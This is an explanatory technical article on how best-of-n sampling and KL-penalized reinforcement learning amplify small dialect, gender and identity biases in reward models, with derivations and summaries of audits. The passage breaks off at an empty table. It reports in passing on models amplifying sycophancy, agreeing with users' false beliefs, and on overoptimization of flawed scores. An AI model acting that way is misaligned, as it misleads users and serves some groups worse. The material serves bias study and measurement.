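# How optimization pressure amplifies small sociodemographic biases in reward models

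## Reward models, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, intended to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on judgments by people or other AI systems, then use it to steer a language or image model toward responses that score well. They can do this while the model is in use, by generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, or beforehand, by adjusting the model's weights through reinforcement learning. In both cases, the scores, including any errors in them, determine which responses people see.

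Suppose a chatbot can explain how to remove a stain from a shirt in either mainstream American English or African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns that many Black Americans speak. Both answers give the same advice equally clearly, but the reward model scores the one in African American Language slightly lower. This gap has no effect if the chatbot shows one answer at random. If it instead draws sixteen answers and shows only the one with the highest score, the gap makes African American Language less likely to appear. Drawing a thousand answers can make it rarer still, even though the scoring error stays the same size. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a gap in *Rejected Dialects*. All 17 reward models they tested scored machine-translated African American Language below its mainstream counterpart, though results for human-written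 pairs were mixed.

### How a reward model gets its scores

To collect training data for a reward model, developers have a language model write two responses to each prompt in a large set, and a labeler marks the better response in each pair. The reward model is often itself a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

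Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until the labelers' actual choices are as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the labeler made.

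Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% among trained labelers in two earlier projects. The Bradley-Terry model converts that disagreement into a difference between scores, so a slight lean among labelers becomes a slight gap. If labelers pick the mainstream answer over an equally good one in African American Language 51 times in 100, the formula implies a gap of log(51/49), or 0.04, though this figure is derived rather than measured. A reward model with that gap fits its training data perfectly but reproduces the labelers' error about quality.

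The formula contains only the difference between two scores, and labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data don't fix the level of the scores from one prompt to the next. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also that such an addition leaves the ideal result of reinforcement learning unchanged. Best-of-n also keeps the same winner. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model's scores so that the starting model's average score is zero before comparing the reward models.

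A scoring error that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt does not change which response wins. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) paired one correct answer with the same problem worded in two dialects and found small score gaps in most of ten reward models. The direction of the gaps changed from task to task. These gaps between prompts affect selection only if they differ across responses to the same prompt, which a test with one answer per problem cannot show.

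### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs only a reward model and a base policy, which is the model that generates responses, before any optimization. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the outputs, which here is a model that gives each possible response a probability. The system draws n responses independently from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights.

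Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of best-of-n outputs. When ties are rare, best-of-n multiplies a response's base probability by about n × u^(n−1), where u is the share of the base policy's output that scores no higher than that response. The multiplier is at most n. At n = 16, this expression gives a multiplier of about 14 for a response at the 99th percentile of scores, 3.3 at the 90th, and 0.0005 at the median.

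Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which response wins. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. The lower-scoring output is selected only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. If the two outputs are the stain-removal answers, the one in African American Language is selected once in 16 times at n = 4 and once in 65,536 times at n = 16, however small the gap in scores. Real responses also vary in quality, which affects their scores too, so a small dialect gap has a much milder effect in practice than in this two-answer example.

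### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

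With no restraint, the maximization runs to an extreme. Xiao and colleagues take two responses that split labelers 51% to 49% and a reward model that reflects the split faithfully. A policy that maximizes the expected score gives the first response every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the policy maximizes

average score − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ base policy)

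The KL divergence is an average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. It is zero when nothing has moved, and its unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat, so a smaller β means more pressure. (Some papers use the letter for the inverse, among them Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where a larger β means more pressure.)

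This problem has an exact solution:

optimized probability = base probability × exp(score/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this solution. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the solution and the divergence is zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and exp(score/β) as the evidence.

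Here, unlike in best-of-n, the size of a score gap matters, and its effect depends on the gap divided by β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β. One can infer little about the optimization pressure in an experiment from β unless one also knows how widely the scores spread.

Actual training only approximates this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the common algorithms, PPO and its relative GRPO, optimize substitutes for the objective above. Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to come close to the solution only near convergence and with a flexible enough model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can take extremely long when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them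 perfectly. The objective is also non-concave, which makes it hard to prove that training will be efficient, and practical algorithms estimate its slope from samples.

The length of training also affects optimization pressure, as β does. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The ideal policy would then put all its probability on the top-scoring response, but their policies moved away from the base model gradually. When they added a penalty, it affected quality much as stopping earlier did. The KL divergence measured at the end of a real training run is therefore a better guide to pressure than the β set at the start.

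### One scale of pressure

KL divergence also gives a way to place best-of-n and reinforcement learning side by side. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with the natural logarithm. That comes to 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,024. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a handy way to picture such numbers: if a system redraws until a response lands in some chosen region, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that region's base probability. By this conversion (a derivation), 1.8 nats is as much movement as confining the model to a favored 16% of its usual output, and 5.9 nats as much as confining it to about one response in 380.

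Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to the true value when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as is usually the case for long free-form text. It is very inaccurate for short answers. In their two-output example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Researchers who use the formula in experiments on yes-or-no decisions or one-word completions can therefore report far more optimization pressure than they applied.

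Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n needs exponentially more samples to increase it. Gao and colleagues went from 1,000 samples to 60,000 to move from about 6 nats to about 10. Reinforcement learning does not have this limitation. In OpenAI's summarization work and similar settings, it typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

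KL divergence orders runs well within one method, but Gao and colleagues conclude that it should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, since a policy can drift in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. As a result, 6 nats of reinforcement learning may select less strongly on the scores, and on their errors, than 6 nats of best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the score reached.

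### Passing a bias on and amplifying it

A group difference in an optimized policy may have existed before optimization, so the natural comparison is the base policy. Shapira and colleagues make this comparison in their study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Amplification means that a group difference grows beyond its size in the base policy as optimization pressure rises. The difference may be in what the model produces, such as the share of answers in each dialect, or in how well it serves people, such as the quality of the answers that speakers of each dialect receive.

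The ideal solution of reinforcement learning separates the two cases neatly. Divide the optimized probability of a mainstream answer M by that of an answer D in African American Language, and take logarithms. As a derivation:

log odds after optimization = log odds in the base policy + (s(M) − s(D))/β

The first term on the right is the base policy's own lean, which does not depend on β and which optimization preserves. The second term includes any scoring error and grows without limit as β shrinks. The table shows the percentage of mainstream answers when there is one answer of each kind and both are equal in quality. A 51% to 49% split among labelers produces the gap of 0.04.

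| KL coefficient β | Base policy 75/25, equal scores | Base policy 50/50, gap of 0.04 | Base policy 75/25, gap of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 51% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 98% | 99% |

An audit of only the finished model could not distinguish these columns, because a result of 75% mainstream answers would not show whether the reward model contributed. Also measuring the base policy, and the model at more than one level of optimization pressure, would show the difference.

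Xiao and colleagues instead measure bias against the labelers' own preferences, and by that standard a policy can be biased even when the reward model reflects those preferences without error. If the base policy gives both answers equal probability, optimization raises the labelers' odds to the power 1/β (again a derivation), so a 60% to 40% split stays the same at β = 1 but becomes 98% to 2% at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way. It attributes the effect to the KL penalty, which uses a single coefficient, β, both to keep the policy near the base and to keep its output varied. When developers lower β to optimize more strongly for the reward model's scores, they also reduce variety.

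Optimization pressure can also narrow or reverse a gap. If the base policy produces 75% mainstream answers and the reward model favors African American Language by 0.04, the same equation gives an even split at β of about 0.036 and a majority of African American Language answers below that. The favored group can also change as pressure increases. Shapira and colleagues show that weak pressure favors the group with the higher average score, while strong pressure gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring responses, and a few of these from the other group can reverse the direction. They write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and attribute them to the learned scores.

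## Kinds of group-dependent scoring error and their measured size

A half-point gap between the scores of two groups can change what a model produces a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the responses with different scores compete with each other.

### Where the group enters

A group attribute can belong to the response. For example, one stain-removal answer may be in African American Language and another in mainstream English, or one short story may have a female surgeon and another a male one. The responses in each pair answer the same prompt, so they compete with each other.

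The attribute can also belong to the prompt, as when a user asks about the stain in African American Language or mentions being Muslim. The candidate responses then compete only with other answers to the same user, but selection can still serve users unequally. If the reward model is worse at telling good answers from bad ones when the question is in African American Language, best-of-16 improves the answers less for people who write that way.

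### Three kinds of error

As a simplified model for the derivations that follow, split the score of a response y to a prompt x into four parts:

s(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x) + δ × g(y) + e(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the response, and the prompt-wide offset b depends only on the prompt. The indicator g is 1 if the response has the group attribute and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean shift δ is the extra score the attribute adds. The standardized shift d is δ divided by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. The random error e averages zero, and noise is unequal when e varies more for one group than for another.

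Suppose a user writes in African American Language to ask about a stain. A reward model that scores every answer to this prompt half a point too low has a prompt-wide offset. If it scores only the answers in African American Language half a point too low, it has a mean shift. If its scores for those answers are correct on average but typically off by a full point in either direction, compared with half a point for answers in mainstream English, it has unequal noise. Noise can also depend on the prompt's group, making the scores for all answers to that user less reliable.

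In practice, a mean shift can vary with the prompt, for example by favoring women in stories about nurses and men in stories about surgeons. The shift could then average zero across all prompts even though it changes which response scores highest in both kinds of story.

### Why a prompt-wide offset cancels

A prompt-wide offset leaves the order of the scores, and so the best-of-n winner, unchanged. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the offset enters the ideal solution like this:

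optimized probability = base probability × exp((s + b)/β) / Z′

The new constant Z′ is the sum of the numerators over all responses to the prompt. Each numerator contains the same factor exp(b/β), so Z′ equals exp(b/β) × Z, and the factor cancels. The optimized probabilities are therefore the same as without the offset, for any b and β.

The offset cancels even though training in practice stops short of the ideal solution. A policy's probabilities for one prompt always add up to one, so the offset raises the average score by b whatever the policy does, and it doesn't change the gradient that training follows. It can add random error when that gradient is estimated from a finite sample of responses. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the average score of the responses sampled for the same prompt, which removes the offset completely.

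The argument assumes that the model doesn't influence which prompts it gets. But in a multi-turn conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the later prompt, so an offset that depends on their content can reward the model for steering the conversation in a particular direction.

### When one cutoff applies to all prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. If they keep every prompt-response pair that scores above a fixed cutoff, they are judging responses to different prompts on the same scale, so the offset again affects which responses are selected.

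In a hypothetical example, two groups of users receive equally good answers. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but a prompt-wide offset lowers one group's scores by 0.5.

| Kept from the group without an offset | Kept from the group with an offset of −0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 |

A stricter cutoff increases the disparity even though the offset stays the same size, so this is also amplification. A model trained on the remaining data would see few examples of one group's questions. A chatbot that declines to answer when its best response scores below a fixed value would also refuse one group more often. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the best response to each prompt, or by comparing each score with the average for its prompt.

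### Converting win rates into mean shifts

Studies of mean shifts often report how frequently the reward model scores one group's response above the other's, which is a win rate. Under some conditions one can convert this into d. Take two equally good responses to the same prompt, one from each group, with independent and normally distributed scores that have the same standard deviation. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and

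win rate = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean shift of d = 0.2 gives a win rate of 55.6%. In the other direction, a win rate of 51% implies d = 0.035, 60% implies 0.36 and 75% implies 0.95.

Independence is the condition that most audits break. Auditors typically take one text, change a word or a spelling, and score both copies. The copies share almost all their content, so their scores rise and fall together and even a tiny shift decides the comparison. If the two scores have a correlation r, the formula becomes

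win rate = Φ(d / √(2(1 − r)))

At r = 0.99, a mean shift of 0.2 gives a win rate of 92%. Win rates from matched copies show the direction of a bias, but not its size unless the correlation is also known.

Effect sizes from paired tests have a similar problem because they normally divide the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps within pairs, which is small when the copies are alike. Multiplying such an effect size by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the paired scores, converts it to d. At r = 0.9, this shrinks it by more than half.

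### Differences between prompts

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared scores across eight academic fields, treating physicists, economists and other professions as social groups. They collected 2,000 titles and abstracts per field from arXiv. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a title, and the response was the paper's real abstract. If the abstracts are equally good in every field, a reward model without group errors should give each field the same average score. In all eight models tested, however, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

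Every prompt in this study belonged to one field and had one response, so the study measures prompt-wide offsets. It suggests that a single cutoff across fields would remove more abstracts from some fields than from others, but it does not show that best-of-n would give an economist a worse answer than it would give a physicist.

Song and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that better reward models are fairer. The two models with the smallest gaps ranked highest on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. But they divided each model's largest gap by its average score, which means little because the scores have no fixed zero, and for one model the result was −112%. They also computed F-statistics, which compare the gaps between fields with the variation inside each field and don't depend on where zero lies. By that measure,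 the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest disparity of the eight.

### Lower accuracy for some groups

Mire and colleagues tested the accuracy of 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They then translated the prompts and responses into African American Language with a set of rules. The models picked the better response 78% of the time in the original English and 74% of the time after translation. Every model did worse, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In the original English, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234", but after translation it scored "1234" higher.

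Both responses in a translated pair are in African American Language, so a constant mean shift cancels between them. The lower accuracy is evidence that the scores are noisier or respond less to quality, either of which would make them less reliable. If the better response always leads by the same true margin and the noise is normally distributed, a fall in accuracy from 78% to 74% corresponds to noise with a standard deviation about 20% larger (a derived figure).

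Some of the drop may come from the translation. The rules changed spelling to represent pronunciation, producing phrases such as "deh owner of deh device". In an earlier validation, linguistics students who speak African American Language rated such translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The study also assumes that the better response remains better after translation.

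In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared how often reward models agree with different groups of users. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people around the world talked with language models and rated the replies. For each person, they measured how often each of nine reward models ranked two replies in the same order as that person had. They then grouped people by each of nine attributes and calculated the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

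| Attribute | Largest difference in agreement, across nine models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |

The differences by ethnicity were statistically significant in all nine models. The differences by religion are harder to interpret, because the gap between the highest and lowest of many groups can be large by chance when some groups are small. One model had a difference of 10.1 points by religion with a p-value of 0.22. The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats every pair of replies as independent even though each person supplied many pairs.

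These differences could have several causes besides unequal noise in the reward model. The participants wrote their own prompts, and some groups may have asked questions whose answers are harder to rank. A group may also want something different from what the reward model favors, such as more creative replies. If a group's members rate less consistently, no reward model could agree with them as often. The study is good evidence that reward models represent some users' judgments better than others', but we can't tell from it how much of the difference is noise.

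### Mean shifts for dialect and identity

On machine-translated texts, Mire and colleagues measured the preference for mainstream English at paired effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03. In another test, they varied only the dialect of the response, which isolates the mean shift. The mainstream response scored higher by 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was in mainstream English, and by 0.34 to 0.85 when the prompt was in African American Language. A model optimized against these scores would therefore tend to answer in mainstream English even when the user writes in African American Language.

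These paired effect sizes overstate d if the two versions' scores are closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the range from 0.34 to 0.96 would become 0.15 to 0.43 (derived here). The human-written comparison covered 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, scored without a prompt. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favor of mainstream English to 0.65 in favor of African American Language. Reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt, so the mixed result doesn't show that the bias is absent. A better test would use chatbot responses written by speakers of the dialect.

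Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman.", at the start of responses. They trained their own reward models on public data that included advice from Reddit, where upvotes indicated which answer was better. Unlike the usual kind, these reward models read two answers together. One, based on the language model Llama 2 7B, was trained on data from a legal advice forum. When it compared two copies of the same answer, the copy with "I am a woman." beat the copy with no prefix 98.8% of the time and the copy with "I am a man." 90.5% of the time.

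The win rate of 90.5% can't be converted to d = 1.85, because that conversion assumes the answers are independent, and they are identical apart from the prefix. In another test, which allows a better estimate, the same researchers put the prefixes on two different answers, one of which had more upvotes. Without prefixes, the reward model picked the more upvoted answer 79% of the time. This fell to 70% when that answer began with "I am a man." and the other with "I am a woman."

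We can derive a rough value of d from that drop if we assume that the difference between the better and the worse answer's scores is normally distributed. The average difference is then 0.81 of its standard deviation at 79% accuracy and 0.52 at 70%, so the prefixes moved it by 0.29 of its standard deviation. At 79% accuracy, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.1 times that of competing answers' scores, which gives d of about 0.3. With the prefixes swapped, accuracy rose to 85%, which implies a similar d of about 0.25. These values are a sixth or a seventh of what the win rate seemed to imply, but still large enough to offset some real differences in quality. The largest loss of accuracy, 18 points, came when the worse answer had the woman prefix and the better one had none.

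Few chatbots begin their answers by stating a gender, so these figures show how sensitive the scores are to identity rather than how often the problem arises. The direction of the bias also depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data generally scored "I am black." highest, followed by "I am hispanic." and then "I am white." On Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses, the order tended to reverse, though with more noise, and responses with no gender prefix scored higher than those with either one. The underlying language models each had a different pattern of preferences before this training but similar patterns after training on the Reddit data, which suggests that the data largely determined the bias.

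In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. In some models, the lowest-scoring responses included "homosexuals" and "blacks" alongside slurs, words for violent crimes and fragments of computer code.

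A low score for a group's name is not necessarily an error, since the name of any group is an odd answer to that question. The researchers therefore compared the scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things to rank higher. Among about 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the human judgments but had an average rank of 6,591 across the reward models. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they see pictures and can ask for context, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

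This is a mean shift in the content of the response, measured only by rank, which can't be converted to d. When the researchers searched for longer responses, the word "Jews" also appeared in the lowest-scoring answers they found for one model, both to the question about the greatest thing ever and to the one about the worst. If the reward model had simply treated the word as negative, it should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. The pattern better fits the researchers' explanation that names of groups appear often in rejected responses in data meant to make models harmless, so the reward model learns to give low scores to mentions of them. Optimization would then make a language model less likely to mention the group, even where a mention would be appropriate.

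Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups. Answers from a United States perspective scored −5.30 on average, compared with −6.10 for Latin America and the Caribbean. Male and female perspectives averaged −5.57 and −5.47, while non-binary ones averaged −6.02. The answers address the same questions, so these are differences among competing responses. They are pure mean shifts only if GPT-4o wrote equally well for every group, and it may have written caricatures of some. The averages also can't be converted into d without the standard deviation of the scores for each question. The 0.8-point difference between the two regions would be a d of 0.27 if that standard deviation were 3, and 0.8 if it were 1.

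### Opinions and stereotypes

People disagree about the best answer to many controversial questions, so scoring error cannot be measured against an agreed true quality. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) instead measures whose opinions reward models score highest. Seven reward models scored the possible answers to questions from US public opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of people in 60 demographic groups.

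The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups by closeness of match tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, with 0.91 among income groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Part of the difference between models may come from their score scales. The percentages depend on the size of the scores, so doubling every score would change the match without changing the rank of any answer. The order of the groups is more informative, though it could also change with the scale.

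Elle also tested whether describing the person asking, with a line such as "I was born as a female." in the prompt, made a difference. The description hardly changed how well the scores matched that group's opinions, and most models did better without it. Telling a reward model that the user belongs to a different group is therefore unlikely to stop it from favoring one group's opinions.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stereotypes. It tests 27 models, some of them language models trained directly on preferences, and examines five leading reward models closely. One of its datasets, StereoSet, gives a short context with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. For example, the anti-stereotypical continuation of "He is an Arab from the Middle East" is "He is a pacifist".

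Skywork-8B, one of the five, looked almost neutral on StereoSet overall. It chose the stereotypical continuation 51% of the time. That average concealed opposite biases:

| Type of stereotype | How often Skywork-8B scored the stereotypical continuation higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

These percentages are converted from the log odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report. The result for religion rests on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. But all five models favored gender stereotypes to some extent, and four favored stereotypes about professions.

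StereoSet comes closer than the other audits to meeting the conditions for converting a win rate to d, because its two continuations are different sentences that follow the same context. Across the five models, the gender stereotype's win rate ran from 52% to 67%. If the sentences are equally good apart from the stereotype and their scores are independent, this corresponds to a d of 0.07 to 0.60 (derived). Sharing a context doesn't violate independence, since competing responses always share a prompt, but sentences written as opposites may resemble each other in other ways, which would make the estimate too high.

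The other gender test, WinoGender, uses sentences about people in various occupations and changes only the pronoun, so its win rates show the direction of a bias but don't convert to d. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. Two other models had no clear preference. Adding an instruction to the prompt to complete the text lowered Skywork-8B's figure from 73% to 61%.

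A reward model can also pass one test and fail the other. ArmoRM-8B was close to neutral on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. The tests measure different things, so a model can give "he" and "she" the same score in a sentence about a nurse and still score "gentle" above "tough" in a description of a woman.

Across the 24 models with RewardBench results, the correlation between benchmark score and the size of the gender bias on WinoGender was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Higher-scoring models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52 respectively, but this association came from differences between families of models built on different base models and disappeared within families.

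InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five models to favor anti-stereotypical continuations overall, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fit the context in 56% of pairs. The other four preferred the sentence that fit in 87% to 95% of pairs. Both InternLM2-7B results depended on the prompt, as did Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B preferred the sentence that fit, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations reversed.

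## How a small mean shift changes which responses win

Most mean shifts that can be estimated from the audits are between 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations of the scores of competing answers. A shift of d = 0.2, near the low end, gives the favored one of two equally good answers a 55.6% chance of scoring higher. This section shows how that advantage changes under stronger selection.

### A covariance decides the direction

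Shapira and colleagues prove two exact formulas for how optimization changes the share of responses with some attribute. They apply the formulas to agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the proofs hold for any attribute, so g can equally mark answers in mainstream English. For the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty,

change in share = Cov(g, exp(s/β)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the base policy's responses to one prompt and Z is the average of exp(s/β) over the same responses. For best-of-n without ties,

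change in share = n × Cov(g, u^(n−1))

where u is again the share of the base policy's output that scores no higher than the response.

Optimization multiplies each response's base probability by a weight, which is exp(s/β)/Z in reinforcement learning and n × u^(n−1) in best-of-n. Both formulas follow from this. The new share is the average of g times the weight, and because the weights average one, subtracting the old share leaves the covariance between g and the weight. An attribute therefore becomes more common if the responses that have it have an average weight above one.

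The two weights respond to different features of the scores. At n = 2 the weight is 2u, which depends only on rank, and the formula reduces (as a derivation) to

change in share = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (W − ½)

In best-of-2 sampling, the shift depends on the win rate, which is how often a response with the attribute beats one without it when both are drawn from the base policy. If half of the base policy's responses have the attribute, a win rate of 55.6% raises that share to 52.8%. Under weak KL-regularized optimization, the share instead changes by about p × (1 − p) times the gap in average score, divided by β, where p is the base share and β is the KL penalty coefficient. Auditors can therefore use win rates to predict the effect of best-of-2 and average scores to predict the effect of light reinforcement learning.

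The two audits usually agree but can disagree. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which labelers prefer one group's responses in nearly every comparison, yet the reward model gives that group a lower average score because a few very low scores outweigh many narrow wins.

### From a mean shift to a share

The same paper also shows that, under stronger pressure, the share changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between g and the score among the responses that the optimized policy currently produces. For a yes-or-no attribute, the log odds of the attribute therefore rise at a rate equal to the current gap in average score between responses with the attribute and those without it (derived). The effect of further pressure depends on whether that gap grows, shrinks or stays constant as the policy changes.

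If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the gap stays put. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(s/β) moves it up by σ²/β without changing its width, so both groups move up together and remain δ apart. The result is

log odds after optimization = log odds in the base policy + δ/β

This is the equation for two single answers from earlier, now extended to two groups of answers that vary in quality.

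Moving a normal distribution up by σ²/β costs σ²/(2β²) nats of KL divergence. Solving for σ/β gives √(2 × KL), and since δ is d times σ,

rise in log odds = δ/β ≈ d × √(2 × KL)

The second step is approximate because the change in the mix of groups also adds to the KL divergence, by about 0.09 nats when a group's share goes from 50% to 71%. Because of the square root, doubling the rise in log odds takes four times as much KL divergence.

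Under the same assumptions, if the winning score in best-of-n is z standard deviations above the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the log odds that the winner has the favored attribute are d × z higher than the base log odds. The winner's average z is about 1.0 at n = 4, 1.8 at n = 16 and 3.3 at n = 1,024. The figures below are derived from these averages, with a base share of 50% and d = 0.2.

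| Pressure | Favored share, calculated directly for best-of-n | Favored share from the KL formula |
|---|---|---|
| n = 4 (0.6 nats) | 55% | 56% |
| n = 16 (1.8 nats) | 59% | 59% |
| n = 1,024 (5.9 nats) | 66% | 67% |
| 10 nats | | 71% |
| 50 nats | | 88% |

These changes are much smaller than those in the earlier example with two fixed answers, because an excellent answer in African American Language still beats a mediocre one in mainstream English. With the dialect shifts of 0.15 to 0.43 derived earlier, the favored share would be 57% to 68% at n = 16 and 62% to about 80% at n = 1,024.

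The last two rows of the table are extrapolations. Under the formula, the policy's typical response at 10 nats scores 4.5 standard deviations above the base average, a level that a normal distribution reaches about once in 250,000 draws. At 50 nats, it scores 10 standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. Nobody can sample enough responses from the base policy to check whether scores that high still follow a normal distribution, or whether the mean shift is still the same size.

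In reinforcement learning, some of the KL divergence comes from drift unrelated to the score. A real run with a KL divergence of 50 nats may therefore have raised the scores, and the favored share with them, by much less than the formula predicts.

### The small cost in average quality

Suppose the two groups' answers are equally good on average and the mean shift is the only scoring error. The shift changes the winner only when the best disfavored answer would otherwise beat the best favored one by less than δ. At n = 16 and d = 0.2, this happens in about 9% of cases, so the favored group's share of wins rises from 50% to 59%.

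In those cases, the losing answer was better by 0 to 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.1 on average. Average quality therefore falls by 9% of 0.1, or 0.009 standard deviations. Best-of-16 raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations over the base policy, so the bias removes about 0.5% of the gain. At n = 1,024, the shift changes more winners, but the gain is also larger, and the bias again removes about 0.5% of it.

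For a base share of 50%, the loss of quality is approximately d²/8 (derived). The change in log odds is proportional to d, so halving a bias of 0.4 halves its effect on the log odds but cuts the loss of quality from 2% to 0.5%. In the ideal solution of reinforcement learning, the mean shift does not reduce quality at a given β, because the weighting improves both groups' answers equally. The bias only uses up some KL divergence that could have gone toward better answers.

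A graph of average quality against n would therefore look almost the same with and without the bias. Under the same normal model, it takes about 130 prompts to distinguish a 59% share from 50% at two standard errors, but about 30,000 prompts per scorer to detect the loss of quality by comparing separate samples from a biased and an unbiased scorer, even if true quality is measured without error. A developer who tracks only average quality could easily miss that one dialect is becoming less common in the model's output.

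### Rare attributes and real differences in quality

Both approximations for weak pressure and the exact formula for reinforcement learning contain the factor p × (1 − p). This factor is largest when half of the base policy's responses have the attribute and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization effectively does not amplify sycophancy when the base policy is confident in its own answer regardless of what the user believes.

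That conclusion holds in percentage points, but a rare group can still lose much of its share. The table gives derived figures for d = 0.2.

| Disfavored answers in the base policy | After best-of-16 | After best-of-1,024 |
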